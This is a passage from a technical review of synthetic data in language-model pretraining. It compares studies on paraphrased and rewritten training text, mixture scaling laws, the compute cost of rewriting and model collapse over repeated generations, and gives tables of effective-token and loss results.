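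SynPro trains its generator while the language model is learning. The generator starts as a one-billion-parameter model that follows instructions, and it either rephrases a page or turns it into questions and answers. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for writing well, staying faithful to the source page, and producing text that is useful to the language model in its current state. To estimate usefulness, Yu and Xiong train the language model briefly on FLAN, a reference set of instructions and answers, then check how much its loss on the new text falls. A large fall means that learning the reference tasks and the new text changes the model's parameters in similar directions. When the language model stops improving, they update the generator, produce a new batch of rewrites and add it to the old ones. Three rounds were enough in their experiments.

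They gave each model between 5% and 15% of the text that the Chinchilla rule recommends. The table shows each model's effective token count and η = (effective tokens − U)/(tokens trained on − U). The count for repetition is from training that ended when the model stopped improving.

| Parameters and fresh tokens | Tokens trained on with SynPro | Effective tokens, repetition | Effective tokens, SynPro | Ratio | η, SynPro |
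|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400M, 0.4B | 13.1B | 2.9B | 9.9B | 3.4 | 0.75 |
| 400M, 0.8B | 48.0B | 6.6B | 34.1B | 5.2 | 0.71 |
| 400M, 1.2B | 61.2B | 7.9B | 67.6B | 8.6 | 1.11 |
| 1.1B, 2.2B | 56.8B | 15.5B | 57.4B | 3.7 | 1.01 |
| 2B, 4.0B | 69.9B | 21.8B | 73.9B | 3.4 | 1.06 |

In three of the five settings, the effective token count is higher than the number of tokens the model processed, so each derived token counts for slightly more than a fresh one. Under Qin and colleagues' constants, those three models could not have exceeded about 24 to 27 billion effective tokens, however many paraphrases they were trained on.

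The two studies measure different things. Yu and Xiong define effective tokens as the amount of fresh text that would give the same performance in one epoch, and they measure performance by average accuracy on nine multiple-choice tests, not by held-out loss. Accuracy rises very slowly at this stage of training. For the 400-million-parameter model, going from 48.0 to 61.2 billion fresh tokens raised the average from 51.21% to 51.33%. The figure of 67.6 billion effective tokens comes from a SynPro average of 51.75%, less than half a point above the average for 61.2 billion fresh tokens.

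Similar gains in score can also convert to very different numbers of effective tokens. In the setting with 0.8 billion fresh tokens, two simplified versions of SynPro scored 49.27% and 49.79%, and the full method scored 50.27%. The 0.52-point gain between the simplified versions corresponds to 13.7 billion effective tokens, while the further 0.48-point gain from the full method corresponds to 2.1 billion.

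Most of SynPro's lead over fresh text comes from CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with short answers. The 1.1-billion-parameter SynPro model scored 45.9% on this test, and the model trained on fresh text scored 40.6%. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a passage, the SynPro model scored 49.2% and the fresh-text model 52.6%. Without CommonsenseQA, SynPro falls behind fresh text at 400 million and 1.1 billion parameters, and its lead at 2 billion shrinks from 0.8 points to 0.2. A reference set of instructions helped to select SynPro's question-and-answer rewrites, and models evidently learn to answer short questions sooner from these rewrites than from web pages.

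SynPro's gain over repetition is much smaller when measured by held-out loss. Yu and Xiong report that on new text from the same web corpus, the 1.1-billion-parameter model reached 2.855 nats per token with repetition and 2.771 with SynPro. Converting that gap with the corrected Chinchilla constants gives SynPro 1.4 times the effective tokens of repetition, and the constants of Qin and colleagues give 1.2 times. Both ratios are rough because the scaling laws come from other corpora, but they are far below the 3.7 in the table. If repetition is worth 15.5 billion tokens, SynPro is worth about 19 to 22 billion, and η is 0.3 to 0.4. SynPro therefore does not refute the limit of one for loss, but it does show that η can exceed one when measured by accuracy, if the rewrites resemble the tests.

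Paraphrasing beats repetition on either measure, but the gain depends heavily on how the text is rewritten. With 0.8 billion fresh tokens, the same generator gave 34.1 billion effective tokens after full reinforcement learning, but only 13.8 billion without reinforcement learning or without its reward for faithfulness. The full training raised the share of the generator's questions and answers that were faithful to the source page from 35% to 96%. The constants that Qin and colleagues fitted for paraphrasing therefore describe one generator with one set of prompts, and a better generator could have a higher ceiling.

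A generator with outside knowledge could also pass some of it on. To test this, Yu and Xiong replaced the generator with the 400-million-parameter model they had trained by repetition, after teaching it to follow instructions. The count fell only from 34.1 to 32.0 billion. The replacement removed most of the generator's outside knowledge, but other companies' models still helped judge its output.

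With its extra text, SynPro took about five times as much processor time per pass over the fresh text as repetition did at 400 million parameters, and 2.6 times as much at 1.1 billion.

### Rewrites that lower the loss on the original text

Qin and colleagues and SynPro both rewrote web pages into forms that look little like web pages. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) asked whether such text makes a model better at predicting ordinary web text. This continues their work on training with unlimited compute and uses the same setting, with 200 million fresh tokens from about 164,000 web pages and a 300-million-parameter model.

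Kim and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite each web page as an encyclopedia article up to 32 times. They mixed the rewrites with the originals and tuned the mixture, the number of epochs and the weight decay for each number of rewrites. The best model trained only on the original pages reached a loss of 3.55 on new web pages. With 32 rewrites per page, the loss fell to 3.41, and by then more rewrites barely lowered it.

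Mixing in original pages helped. In a test that joined each page end to end with two rewrites of it, a model that also trained on a separate stream of original pages reached 3.456, while one without that stream reached 3.521.

Kim and colleagues then changed how they arranged the rewrites for training. Ordinary training shuffles them, so two versions of a page rarely appear together. The team instead joined all the versions of a page into one long "megadoc", with the original last. The original may work best at the end because predicting a detailed page from its simpler summaries is harder and more instructive than the reverse. A second kind of megadoc, called latent thoughts, splits the original into pieces and inserts the generator's short explanation of how each piece leads to the next.

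The gains are expressed as data efficiency, the factor by which the fresh text would have to grow for a model trained without rewrites to match the loss of one trained with them. The table also gives a rough value for each generated token, calculated from the average length of the generated texts.

| Method, 32 generated texts per page | Data efficiency | Generated tokens | Worth of each, as a fraction of a fresh token |
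|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled rewrites | 1.48 | 3.7B | 2.6% |
| Rewrites joined in megadocs | 1.64 | 3.7B | 3.4% |
| Latent thoughts | 1.80 | 2.2B | 7% |

These fractions are much smaller than any η in the SynPro table, partly because the comparison is stricter. The model without rewrites had already trained on its text for many epochs, so repetition had provided much of the possible gain. Each fresh token in the count would also be repeated during training.

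The efficiency figures also come from inverting a fitted law, loss = 1.89 + 1.30/U^0.23, so they depend on its exponent. If the exponent were 0.366, as in the corrected Chinchilla fit, and the floor stayed at 1.89, the shuffled rewrites would count as 1.27 times the fresh text instead of 1.48. The order of the three methods would not change, because it follows directly from the measured losses.

Megadocs help mainly by letting training go on longer. At 32 generated texts per page, the best run with shuffled rewrites read the original pages for 16 epochs and drew 75% of its training text from the stream that contained the rewrites. The best run with megadocs read the pages for 32 epochs, drew 90% of its text from that stream, and trained for about five times as many steps. When Kim and colleagues trained on megadocs with the settings tuned for shuffled rewrites, megadocs still did better,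 but their advantage no longer grew with the number of generated texts.

The levelling-off at 32 rewrites is hard to reconcile with the law of Qin and colleagues. With their constants, the paraphrase ceiling for 300 million parameters and 200 million fresh tokens is about 310 times the fresh text, so going from 16 to 32 rewrites should nearly double the effective tokens. But they made at most 16 paraphrases per document, so that ceiling is an extrapolation even for a small model. The training recipes also differ, since Kim and colleagues let their models reread the rewrites.

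As in the other studies, the generator contained far more information than the fresh text. Kim and colleagues argue that this does not explain the gains. Their best evidence comes from training a larger model on the same pages and rewrites. If the rewrites helped only by adding knowledge that a weak model lacked, a stronger model should gain less. Instead, for all three methods, the reduction in loss was at least 0.06 nats larger with 1.5 billion parameters than with 300 million.

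## The synthetic share as a separate term in the loss

If a rewritten token simply counts as a fraction of a fresh token, a developer with plenty of natural text should never replace any of it with rewrites. The loss should also approach the same irreducible value, E, with enough text of either kind.

A rival group of studies starts from the fact that a model trained on a mixture learns to imitate that mixture. Adding rewrites therefore changes the model's target as well as the amount of text, and this changes E. Some rewrites could then be worth more than the natural text they replace, and it might be that no amount of natural text makes up for leaving them out.

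### A separate law for each mixture

For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models at Meta, with 100 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. Their natural text was an unfiltered web crawl. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model produced three kinds of synthetic text: web pages rewritten in the style of an encyclopedia, web pages rewritten as questions and answers, and textbooks written from outlines. Each kind made up one-third, two-thirds or all of the training text, and the team fitted a separate Chinchilla law to each mixture.

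Rewrites alone were no better than web text alone, but mixtures of the two were much better. At larger data budgets, a model trained on one-third rewrites reached a given loss five to ten times faster than one trained on web text. The mixture of one-third encyclopedia-style rewrites and two-thirds web text also had the lowest fitted E. Textbooks were less useful. At a one-third share, they beat web text only beyond about 20 billion tokens, and at two-thirds they did worse.

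About 400 further runs searched for the best synthetic share. For encyclopedia-style rewrites it was about 30% at every scale, and for questions and answers it fell from about 50% in small runs towards 30% in larger ones. These figures are approximate because the runs included shares of 20% and 50% but none in between.

The unfiltered crawl was also a weak baseline. One published example turns a shop's page for a Porsche engine part into tidy prose, and a developer could get some of the same benefit by filtering out such pages. Kang and colleagues also did not count the compute needed to generate the rewrites.

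### A saturating law for synthetic mathematics

Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, studied a case in which all of the added text is synthetic. (They are a different group from Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, who wrote the paraphrase law.) Their system, SynthLLM, extracts topics and concepts from about 520,000 web documents on mathematics, recombines them, and has one model write new questions and another answer them. The team then continued training three Llama models that had already learned from ordinary text, and measured the error rate on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. The results fitted this law:

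error rate = B/(D₀ + D^β) + E

D is the number of synthetic tokens, and D₀ stands for what the model had already learned about mathematics. The error rate is B/D₀ + E with no synthetic text, and it falls towards E as D grows. The formula fitted poorly without D₀.

The law correctly predicted the error rates of the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models at 4.5 billion tokens, the largest set. Qin, Dong and colleagues then extrapolated it and concluded that gains level off near 300 billion tokens, about 67 times as many as they had used.

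| Synthetic tokens | 3B model, accuracy | 8B model, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 billion (measured) | 60.0% | 71.3% |
| 300 billion (forecast) | 80.9% | 81.6% |
| 1 trillion (forecast) | 83.1% | 82.6% |
| 4 trillion (forecast) | 84.4% | 83.2% |

In the forecasts, the smaller model overtakes the larger one below a trillion tokens, which is hard to believe. The 300-billion figure depends on the fitted floors, which are probably wrong by at least a few points.

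In a smaller experiment that is more informative about rewriting, the team generated up to 300,000 questions from only 2,000 documents, using several methods. Accuracy stopped improving when the new questions were rephrased versions of existing ones, but it kept rising when the generator combined concepts in new ways. How soon synthetic text stops helping therefore depends on how it is made, and the law has no constant for this.

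### A floor that depends on the share

Neither study has a formula that gives E for any share of synthetic text. Roberts and colleagues supplied one in October 2026. With f for the synthetic share and k for the number of times the model reads the natural text, their law is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(f) + P(1 − f)^s (k − 1)

The last term is the overfitting penalty of Lovelace and colleagues, reduced as rewrites dilute the repeated text. It is zero when k is one or less. The data term counts every training token in full, whether human-written or synthetic. E(f) represents the effect of rewriting.

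To derive E(f), Roberts and colleagues imagine a model of unlimited size trained on unlimited text. It would reproduce the training mixture exactly, and its remaining loss would be the unpredictability of the test text plus a penalty for the mismatch between the mixture and the test text. They divide the test text into a part that natural text predicts better and a part that rewrites predict better. This gives

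E(f) = E₀ − λₙ ln[1 − (1 − ρₙ)f] − λₛ ln[ρₛ + (1 − ρₛ)f]

The constant ρₙ is the probability of the first part under rewrites divided by its probability under natural text, and ρₛ is the probability of the second part under natural text divided by its probability under rewrites. The λ constants set the weight of each part. The λₙ term grows with f because rewrites replace natural text that the model needs. The λₛ term shrinks with f because the model learns things from rewrites that natural text covers badly. The best share is where the two effects balance.

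The test text here is Paloma, a collection of 16 sources that includes web pages, Wikipedia, social media and computer code. Losses are in bits per byte, averaged with equal weight for each source. The published constants give these floors:

| Synthetic share | E(f), bits per byte | Change from natural text alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.806 | |
| 10% | 0.730 | −0.076 |
| 33% | 0.723 | −0.083 |
| 50% | 0.725 | −0.080 |
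| 100% | 0.790 | −0.015 |

Raising the share of rewrites from zero to 10% gives over 90% of the gain, and the curve is nearly flat from there to 50%. The smallest nonzero share tested was 10%, and the fitted ρₛ sits at the lowest value allowed, so the data barely constrain the shape of the curve below 10%.

The fitted curve is probably not a true limit either. A perfect model trained on one-third rewrites would, in the worst case, assign a natural document two-thirds of the probability that one trained only on natural text would, because two-thirds of its training text was natural. That adds 0.4 nats to the loss on the whole document, or less than 0.001 nats per token if the document has 500 tokens. The λₙ term at that share is about 0.03 nats per token. E(f) therefore seems to include some loss from finite training, and it is safer to treat it as a shift in loss that stayed constant over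 the range of compute in the experiments.

### The cost of generating rewrites

The law of Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis and the mixtures of Kang and colleagues leave out the compute that the rewriter uses. Roberts and colleagues include it. Training takes about 6N operations per token. A rewriter with N_r parameters needs about 2N_r operations to read each token of the source and another 2N_r to write each token of the new version. If the two versions have the same length, the total is

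compute = 6ND + 4N_r f D

Their largest model had 21.9 billion parameters and trained on 76 billion tokens, 32% of them rewritten by the 1.7-billion-parameter model SmolLM2. Training took 6 × 21.9 billion × 76 billion, or about 1.0 × 10^22, operations. Rewriting took 4 × 1.71 billion × 0.32 × 76 billion, or about 1.7 × 10^20, which is 1.6% of the total. This percentage depends only on f and the relative sizes of the two models, because the number of training tokens cancels out.

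| Model being trained | Rewriter | Synthetic share | Rewriting as a share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22B | 1.7B | 32% | 1.6% |
| 0.55B | 1.7B | 32% | 40% |
| 3B | 3B | 71% | 32% |
| 1B | 7B | 33% | 61% |

The last row describes a one-billion-parameter model in the experiments of Kang and colleagues. Counting the Mistral model's compute would multiply the compute per training token by 2.6, so a speed-up of five to ten times would shrink to between two and four times.

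This accounting assigns all the compute for rewriting to a single run, although a developer can reuse the same rewrites for many models. But it omits the rewriter's own training, which for SmolLM2 took about 1.1 × 10^23 operations, eleven times as much as the 22-billion-parameter run. It also assumes that arithmetic limits the speed of generation. The limit is often how fast a processor can move data in and out of memory, so generation takes more processor time than the formula implies.

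### When natural text is plentiful

In the first of two settings, Roberts and colleagues had more natural text than any model needed. They used FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages filtered for educational value, and the rewrites of it that Niklaus and colleagues had made with SmolLM2 in their four formats. They trained models at eleven synthetic shares from 0 to 100%, using between 3 × 10^18 and 9 × 10^19 operations, and did larger runs on natural text alone.

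When the compute used for rewriting is counted, the estimated best share rises from under 10% at the smallest budget to 32% at 10^22 operations. Rewriting takes a smaller fraction of the compute as the trained model grows, so the best share approaches the 33% at which E(f) is lowest. This fits well with the steady 30% that Kang and colleagues found for encyclopedia-style rewrites without counting the compute used to produce them, though the two studies used different natural text and different tests.

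The team then trained four models at 10^22 operations, 33 times the largest budget they had used to make the forecast. All had 21.9 billion parameters and 76 billion training tokens. The model with the predicted share had the lowest loss, 1.1% below the forecast. Selected results, in bits per byte:

| Test text | Natural text only | 32% rewrites | 50% rewrites | Rewrites only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
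| Average of 16 sources | 1.061 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 1.052 |
| Programming languages | 1.106 | 0.694 | 0.680 | 0.698 |
| RedPajama (mixed sources) | 0.946 | 0.775 | 0.777 | 0.826 |
| 4chan | 1.162 | 1.023 | 1.034 | 1.143 |
| Wikipedia | 0.726 | 0.716 | 0.723 | 0.789 |
| RefinedWeb | 0.894 | 0.887 | 0.891 | 0.943 |
| C4 English web pages | 0.827 | 0.828 | 0.833 | 0.874 |

The improvement of 0.078 bits per byte is very large for models of this size, but a third of it comes from programming languages and more than 40% from five social-media sources. The rewrites made almost no difference on ordinary web pages, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions barely changed, from 61.9% to 62.2%.

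The pattern suggests that the rewrites mostly supplied things that FineWeb-Edu lacks. Its pages are nearly all plain prose and simple lists, with almost no headings or code, whereas the rewrites contain many headings and tables. Removing any one type of line from the rewrites, such as headings or tables, raised the loss. In their own data, Kang and colleagues similarly found that some tokens that were common in the test text but rare in a training set, such as a blank line between paragraphs, raised the loss. But they also found that the unfiltered crawl matched the test text's token frequencies more closely than any synthetic set did, and it still gave worse models than the mixtures. A match in token frequencies is evidently not enough to predict which text is best.

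The best share therefore depends on the test. It levels off at 33% for Paloma and 77% for multiple-choice questions, and reaches 100% for mathematics and code. At 10^22 operations, training on rewrites alone instead of natural text alone cut the loss on code from 1.04 to 0.53 bits per byte.

A constant shift in the floor is awkward to express in effective tokens. Roberts and colleagues estimate that a developer using natural text alone would need five times as many tokens to match the best mixture at 10^22 operations. In that estimate, the model grows along with the text, and their fitted curves imply 32 times the compute. At a fixed model size, the data term would have to fall from 0.12 to about 0.04 bits per byte, which takes more than a hundred times as many natural tokens. At some larger scale, the effective token count becomes infinite, because the remaining data and size terms are smaller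 than the shift. One version of the fit puts this point at 3.6 × 10^26 operations and another at 1.75 × 10^24. The second version also gives a factor of twelve instead of five, with an interval from 6 to 45.

### When natural text is scarce

The second setting is closer to the problem of a leading developer, who has used up the good text and has no stronger model to rewrite it. Roberts and colleagues used only 5 billion natural tokens. For each model size, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, they trained a rewriter of the same size on one pass through this text. They then taught it the four formats using only 7 million tokens of rewrites, which GLM-5.2, a much stronger model, had produced from 1,000 documents.

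Compute is measured in epochs, the number of times a model could train on the natural text if all the compute went to repeating it. With a budget of 24 epochs and a synthetic share of 0.71, the 3-billion-parameter model trained on about 81 billion tokens. It trained on the natural text 4.7 times and on about 58 billion tokens of rewrites once. Generating the rewrites used almost a third of the compute.

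At that size, the best share rose from 0.13 with a budget of three epochs to 0.71 with a budget of 24. With repetition alone, the loss on Paloma after 24 epochs was 1.512 bits per byte, and the best checkpoint from that run had a loss of 1.241. The best mixture finished at about 1.165. At every model size, some mixture beat the best run on natural text alone. On multiple-choice questions, however, repetition was better up to a budget of six epochs, and for the 550-million-parameter model it was better at nearly every budget.

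To test the law, the team fitted it to budgets of up to 18 epochs and forecast the loss at 21 and 24. The forecasts for the best mixture were within 0.74% of the measured loss. The law was less accurate at predicting the best synthetic share. For the largest model it gave 0.47 instead of 0.71, which raised the loss by up to 1.14%, or about 0.013 bits per byte.

They also replaced the repetition penalty with the 2023 discount on repeated text. The version with the discount explained 62% to 87% of the variation in loss, depending on model size, while the version with the penalty explained at least 96%. This result favours a separate penalty for repeated natural text, but it does not test whether rewritten tokens should be discounted, because no model was trained on the same rewrite twice.

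### Whether rewriting stops helping large models

The 22-billion-parameter run conflicts with the projection that paraphrasing stops being useful at about 7 billion parameters. The model was trained on about 52 billion natural tokens and 24 billion rewritten ones. By the paraphrase law's constants, the rewrites would count as only about 8 billion fresh tokens, so the mixture should have done slightly worse than 76 billion natural tokens, but it did much better.

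In an appendix that Roberts and colleagues call a direct test of the paraphrase law, they measure the gain from rewriting at nine budgets spanning a factor of more than 3,000 in compute. The gain follows a single curve in f to within about 0.004 bits per byte. The appendix does not fit the law to their runs, but the result is still good evidence. Over the same range, the fitted data term falls from 0.29 to 0.12, and if rewrites helped by acting as extra tokens, their benefit should have shrunk with it.

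The two groups agree on the rewriter, since both used SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion parameters, but they differ in three other ways that matter.

The main difference is the supply of text. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis paraphrased the same documents that the model was already reading, and asked how much this added. In the 22-billion-parameter run, the rewrites came from a collection much larger than the run needed, so most of them probably restated pages the model never read in the original. Such a rewrite brings new content, so there is no reason to expect it to be worth as little as a seventeenth version of a page the model has already read. The data-limited runs are a closer match to the paraphrase experiment, and there the two laws do not conflict. Under the paraphrase law, rewrites can add up to about four times the natural text for a model with 3 billion parameters and 5 billion natural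 tokens.

The best synthetic share also depends on the test text. In the fits by Roberts and colleagues, it was zero for C4, RefinedWeb and Wikipedia at every budget they tested. A developer who measured loss only on such pages would conclude, as the paraphrase law implies, that rewriting does not help a large model.

The paraphrase law ignores the compute needed to generate rewrites, so it should favour them more, yet it is the one that predicts no benefit. At 22 billion parameters, rewriting takes so little compute that leaving it out hardly affects the comparison.

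The 22-billion-parameter run therefore disproves the claim that rewriting cannot help large models. The narrower claim, that paraphrasing text a large model has already read adds few effective tokens, is still untested. Testing it would require a model of at least 7 billion parameters, trained on a fixed corpus with many paraphrases of each page.

The studies also disagree about which terms the rewrites change. Kang and colleagues found a lower fitted E for every mixture of web text and rewrites than for web text alone, which is consistent with a floor that moves. In the later fits by Ardalani and colleagues, making one-third of the text question-and-answer rewrites left E almost unchanged (1.41 against 1.42), and the size and data terms changed instead. Roberts and colleagues assume that only E changes. When they checked, the best number of training tokens shifted with f by up to 20%, but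 ignoring the shift raised the loss by at most 0.0015 bits per byte. In separate fits, a lower E and a steeper exponent can substitute for each other with little effect on the predicted loss, so the direct comparison of losses at nine budgets is better evidence, though it covers only models close to the best size for their compute.

### The rewriter's own knowledge

Rewrites might help only because the rewriting model adds information that the natural text lacks. If so, rewriting would be a way to copy a stronger model, and would be of little use to a developer training the strongest one.

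The 22-billion-parameter run is only an apparent exception. Its model had a lower loss than the rewriter on 10 of the 16 Paloma sources and a nearly equal average loss, 0.983 against 0.972. But the rewriter was the instruction-tuned version of SmolLM2, and instruction tuning makes a model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. The version before instruction tuning had an average loss of 0.943, and the new model beat it on only three sources. SmolLM2 was also trained on large collections of code and mathematics, the areas where rewriting helped most.

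Roberts and colleagues found no relation between the best synthetic share for a source and how well the rewriter predicted that source's text (a rank correlation of 0.03). The best share tended to be higher for sources that the model trained on natural text predicted badly (a correlation of 0.47). With only 16 sources, both correlations are weak evidence.

The experiments with home-made rewriters are more convincing, because those rewriters had learned from almost nothing except the 5 billion natural tokens. Two other models judged the rewrites and preferred SmolLM2's to those of each home-made rewriter in at least 61% of comparisons. Some of the home-made text contained errors, such as the step "62 x 5 = 252" in a mathematical problem, but mixtures that included this text still beat repetition.

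However, when the team trained the one-billion-parameter rewriter further on outside instruction data, following SmolLM2's published recipe, the models trained on its rewrites had lower loss in all 15 comparisons, by 0.046 bits per byte on average. Programming languages and RedPajama accounted for 80% of that gain. The format and subject matter that a rewriter picks up from instruction data evidently carry over to models trained on its rewrites, and the benefit is again largest where the natural text is weakest.

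Kang and colleagues compared Llama models as rewriters and found that the 8-billion-parameter model produced better training text than the 3-billion-parameter model. The 70-billion-parameter model gave no further improvement and was worse for encyclopedia-style rewrites. If the rewriter's knowledge were the main benefit, the largest model should have produced the best training text.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, removed the stronger model almost entirely. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of web documents. Next they used a small embedding model to find pairs of related documents, such as two pages on the same subject, and trained their model to write the second when given the first. The trained model then wrote new documents based on each page in the set, without instructions or sample rewrites. From a forum post about coffee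 houses in San Diego, it produced an essay on espresso machines and a promotional article comparing the city with New York.

They compared three models trained on the same number of tokens. The first trained on the fixed set repeated 20 times, the second on a mixture of the fixed set and the new documents, and the third, the upper bound, on a much larger amount of distinct natural text.

| | 200 billion training tokens | 1 trillion training tokens |
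|---|---|---|
| Fixed natural text | 10 billion | 50 billion |
| Synthetic text in the mixture | 75 billion | 125 billion |
| Question accuracy, repetition only | 49.5% | 56.6% |
| Gain from synthetic text | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| Gain from more natural text | 5.1 points | 1.5 points |

The synthetic text gave 42% of the possible gain in accuracy in the smaller experiment and 49% in the larger one. But its share of the possible improvement in held-out loss on a collection of web pages fell from about half to a sixth, and in the larger experiment it lowered that loss by only 0.004 nats. The upper bound in the larger experiment is also lower than it should be, because Yang and colleagues had only 482 billion distinct tokens and so trained the model that sets it on the same text about twice.

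The comparison does not count the compute used to generate the new documents. By the formula above, generating 75 billion tokens with a model of the same size adds about 25% to the compute of the smaller experiment, and generating 125 billion adds about 8% to the larger one. Spending that compute on more repetition would probably have helped little, because the model trained on repeated text had already seen it 20 times.

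Automated checks found factual errors in 15% of the new documents in the smaller experiment and 9% in the larger one, compared with 2% of real documents. A model can therefore gain from its own restatements of a corpus without any new facts, even when some of the restatements are false. Yang and colleagues think the gain comes from relations between documents, which ordinary training on one document at a time misses.

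### Smaller gains on stronger natural text

How much E shifts depends on the natural text. Roberts and colleagues repeated part of their first experiment, replacing FineWeb-Edu with DCLM, another filtered web collection. Models trained on natural text from DCLM had a lower loss on Paloma than those trained on FineWeb-Edu in all 77 matched comparisons. Adding rewrites to DCLM lowered the floor by only 0.006 bits per byte, compared with 0.083 for FineWeb-Edu, and the best share of rewrites was 8% instead of 33%.

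Switching the natural text from FineWeb-Edu to DCLM had a larger effect than rewriting it. The fitted floor for natural text alone was 0.806 for FineWeb-Edu and 0.678 for DCLM, a gap of 0.128. Much of the benefit of rewriting FineWeb-Edu may therefore come from restoring what its filter had removed.

On DCLM, rewriting may not be worth the extra compute in small models. The team's smaller test used a model with 550 million parameters. At a share of 10%, SmolLM2's rewriting would add about 20% to the compute, which they did not count in this test. By their constants for DCLM, spending that 20% on a larger model and more natural text would lower the loss by about 0.011 bits per byte, nearly twice the 0.006 gained from the rewrites. At 22 billion parameters, the extra compute would be negligible and a gain of 0.006 would be worth having if it persisted at that size, but they did not train a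 DCLM model with rewrites above 669 million parameters.

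## Training on model output over several generations

In the rewriting experiments, one model rewrites some pages and a second model trains on them, but no one trains a third model on the second model's output. On the web the process can continue, because people publish the second model's output and later crawls collect it.

Training models on the output of earlier models can cause damage that Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They define it as a process in which one generation's output pollutes the next generation's training set. A model first loses information about rare events. Later, its output bears little resemblance to the original text and usually varies much less.

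Other researchers define collapse differently. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some require the loss on human text to grow without limit, others require only that it rise, and one requires only that extra data help less than the usual scaling law predicts. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse, while another team cited the same chart as evidence that collapse had not happened.

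The outcome also depends on what happens to the human text. Each generation may train only on the previous one's output, on the human text together with all the output so far, or on a corpus in which models wrote a fixed share and no labels show which part.

### Estimating an average from its own samples

A simple statistical problem shows how much the first two cases differ. Suppose a statistician estimates the mean of a quantity with variance σ² by averaging n real samples. The expected squared error is σ²/n. The statistician then draws n new samples from a distribution with the same variance, centred on the estimate, and averages those. The second average contains the first error plus an independent one of the same expected size, so its expected squared error is 2σ²/n. After t generations, counting the real samples as the first, the expected squared error is tσ²/n, the same as from averaging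 n/t real samples.

If the statistician keeps all the samples, the pool at generation t holds tn of them, and only the newest n bring a new error. These are 1/t of the pool, so they move the average by only 1/t of their own error. The expected squared error becomes

(σ²/n)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, so the whole pool is worth between 0.61n and n real samples, however large it grows. The table starts from 1,000 real samples.

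| Generation | Worth in real samples if each generation replaces the data | Size of the pool if the data accumulate | Worth of the pool in real samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 500 | 2,000 | 800 |
| 5 | 200 | 5,000 | 683 |
| 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 645 |
| 100 | 10 | 100,000 | 612 |

Accumulating data across generations keeps the error from growing without bound, but the added synthetic samples still make the estimate worse. At the second generation, 1,000 synthetic samples reduce the pool's value by the equivalent of 200 real samples, a token effectiveness η of −0.2. The average of the real samples already uses all the information in them, so synthetic samples drawn from that average can only add noise.

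*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) proved the 1.645 bound for linear regression. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extended it to a broad family of statistical models for large datasets. Both proofs assume that the model has the right form and that sampling noise is the only source of error. A neural network also makes errors because its size is limited and its training is imperfect, and nothing guarantees that those errors stay bounded.

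A developer with limited compute may not be able to train on the whole pool. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *Collapse or Thrive?* by training each generation on a fixed-size random sample of everything accumulated so far. The error rose higher than with the full pool but usually levelled off. When the same procedure is used to estimate an average, the effective sample size also levels off, at about 0.34n real samples.

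### Losing rare events

Averages are a poor guide to rare events, which disappear much sooner. An event expected to appear once in a corpus is missing from the first corpus 37% of the time. If each new corpus is the same size and is sampled at random from the frequencies in the last one, the event has vanished by the tenth corpus 84% of the time. Once the event has vanished, it cannot return unless the developer kept the older text.

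Complete collapse, in which only one outcome remains, takes far longer. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the expected number of generations grows in proportion to the size of the corpus. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before they noticed it. Schaeffer and colleagues do expect the loss of rare text to be a real problem that may affect minority groups most, though its speed and extent are unknown.

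### Language models trained on the previous model's text

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect of replacing training text with model output on OPT-125m, a pretrained Meta model with 125 million parameters. They first trained it further on WikiText-2, a small set of Wikipedia articles, which cut its perplexity on held-out articles from 115 to 34. They then gave it each block of 64 tokens from the training set, had it write the next 64, and trained the next generation on the result. Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, or 0.46 to 0.60 nats per token. When they included a random 10% of the original text in each generation's training set, the model became only slightly worse. In one of their examples, a ninth-generation model continues a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

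The generated text in this experiment varied unusually little because the model used beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing each token at random. Uncommon phrasing was therefore missing from the first generated set onwards.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues started with TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories with 470 million tokens, and trained every generation of models from scratch. The models had 9 to 126 million parameters. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size, which either replaced the older text or was added to it. By the fourth generation, replacing the text had raised the loss by 0.5 to 0.7 nats at every model size, while adding to it had lowered the loss by about 0.1.

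The smallest model's results can be expressed as equivalent numbers of fresh tokens. Its loss was 1.82 after one pass over the full collection and 2.56 after one pass over a fifth of it. Curves through these two points give the third column of the table, and the last column is calculated with the formulas for an average.

| Training text | Held-out loss (nats per token) | Fresh tokens for the same loss | Formula for an average |
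|---|---|---|---|
| Original stories | 1.82 | 470M | 470M |
| Replaced, fourth generation | 2.39 | 120M to 135M | 118M |
| Replaced, tenth generation | 2.91 | 45M to 65M | 47M |
| Replaced by ever larger sets, fourth generation | 2.18 | 170M to 215M | 226M |
| Accumulated, fourth generation | 1.74 | 560M to 690M | 330M |

The third column is rough because it rests on only two measured points, and the tenth-generation and accumulated figures are extrapolations. Still, the formula for an average describes replacement surprisingly well. It underestimates the benefit of accumulation because a network does not learn everything in one pass through its text, so further training on similar stories still helps.

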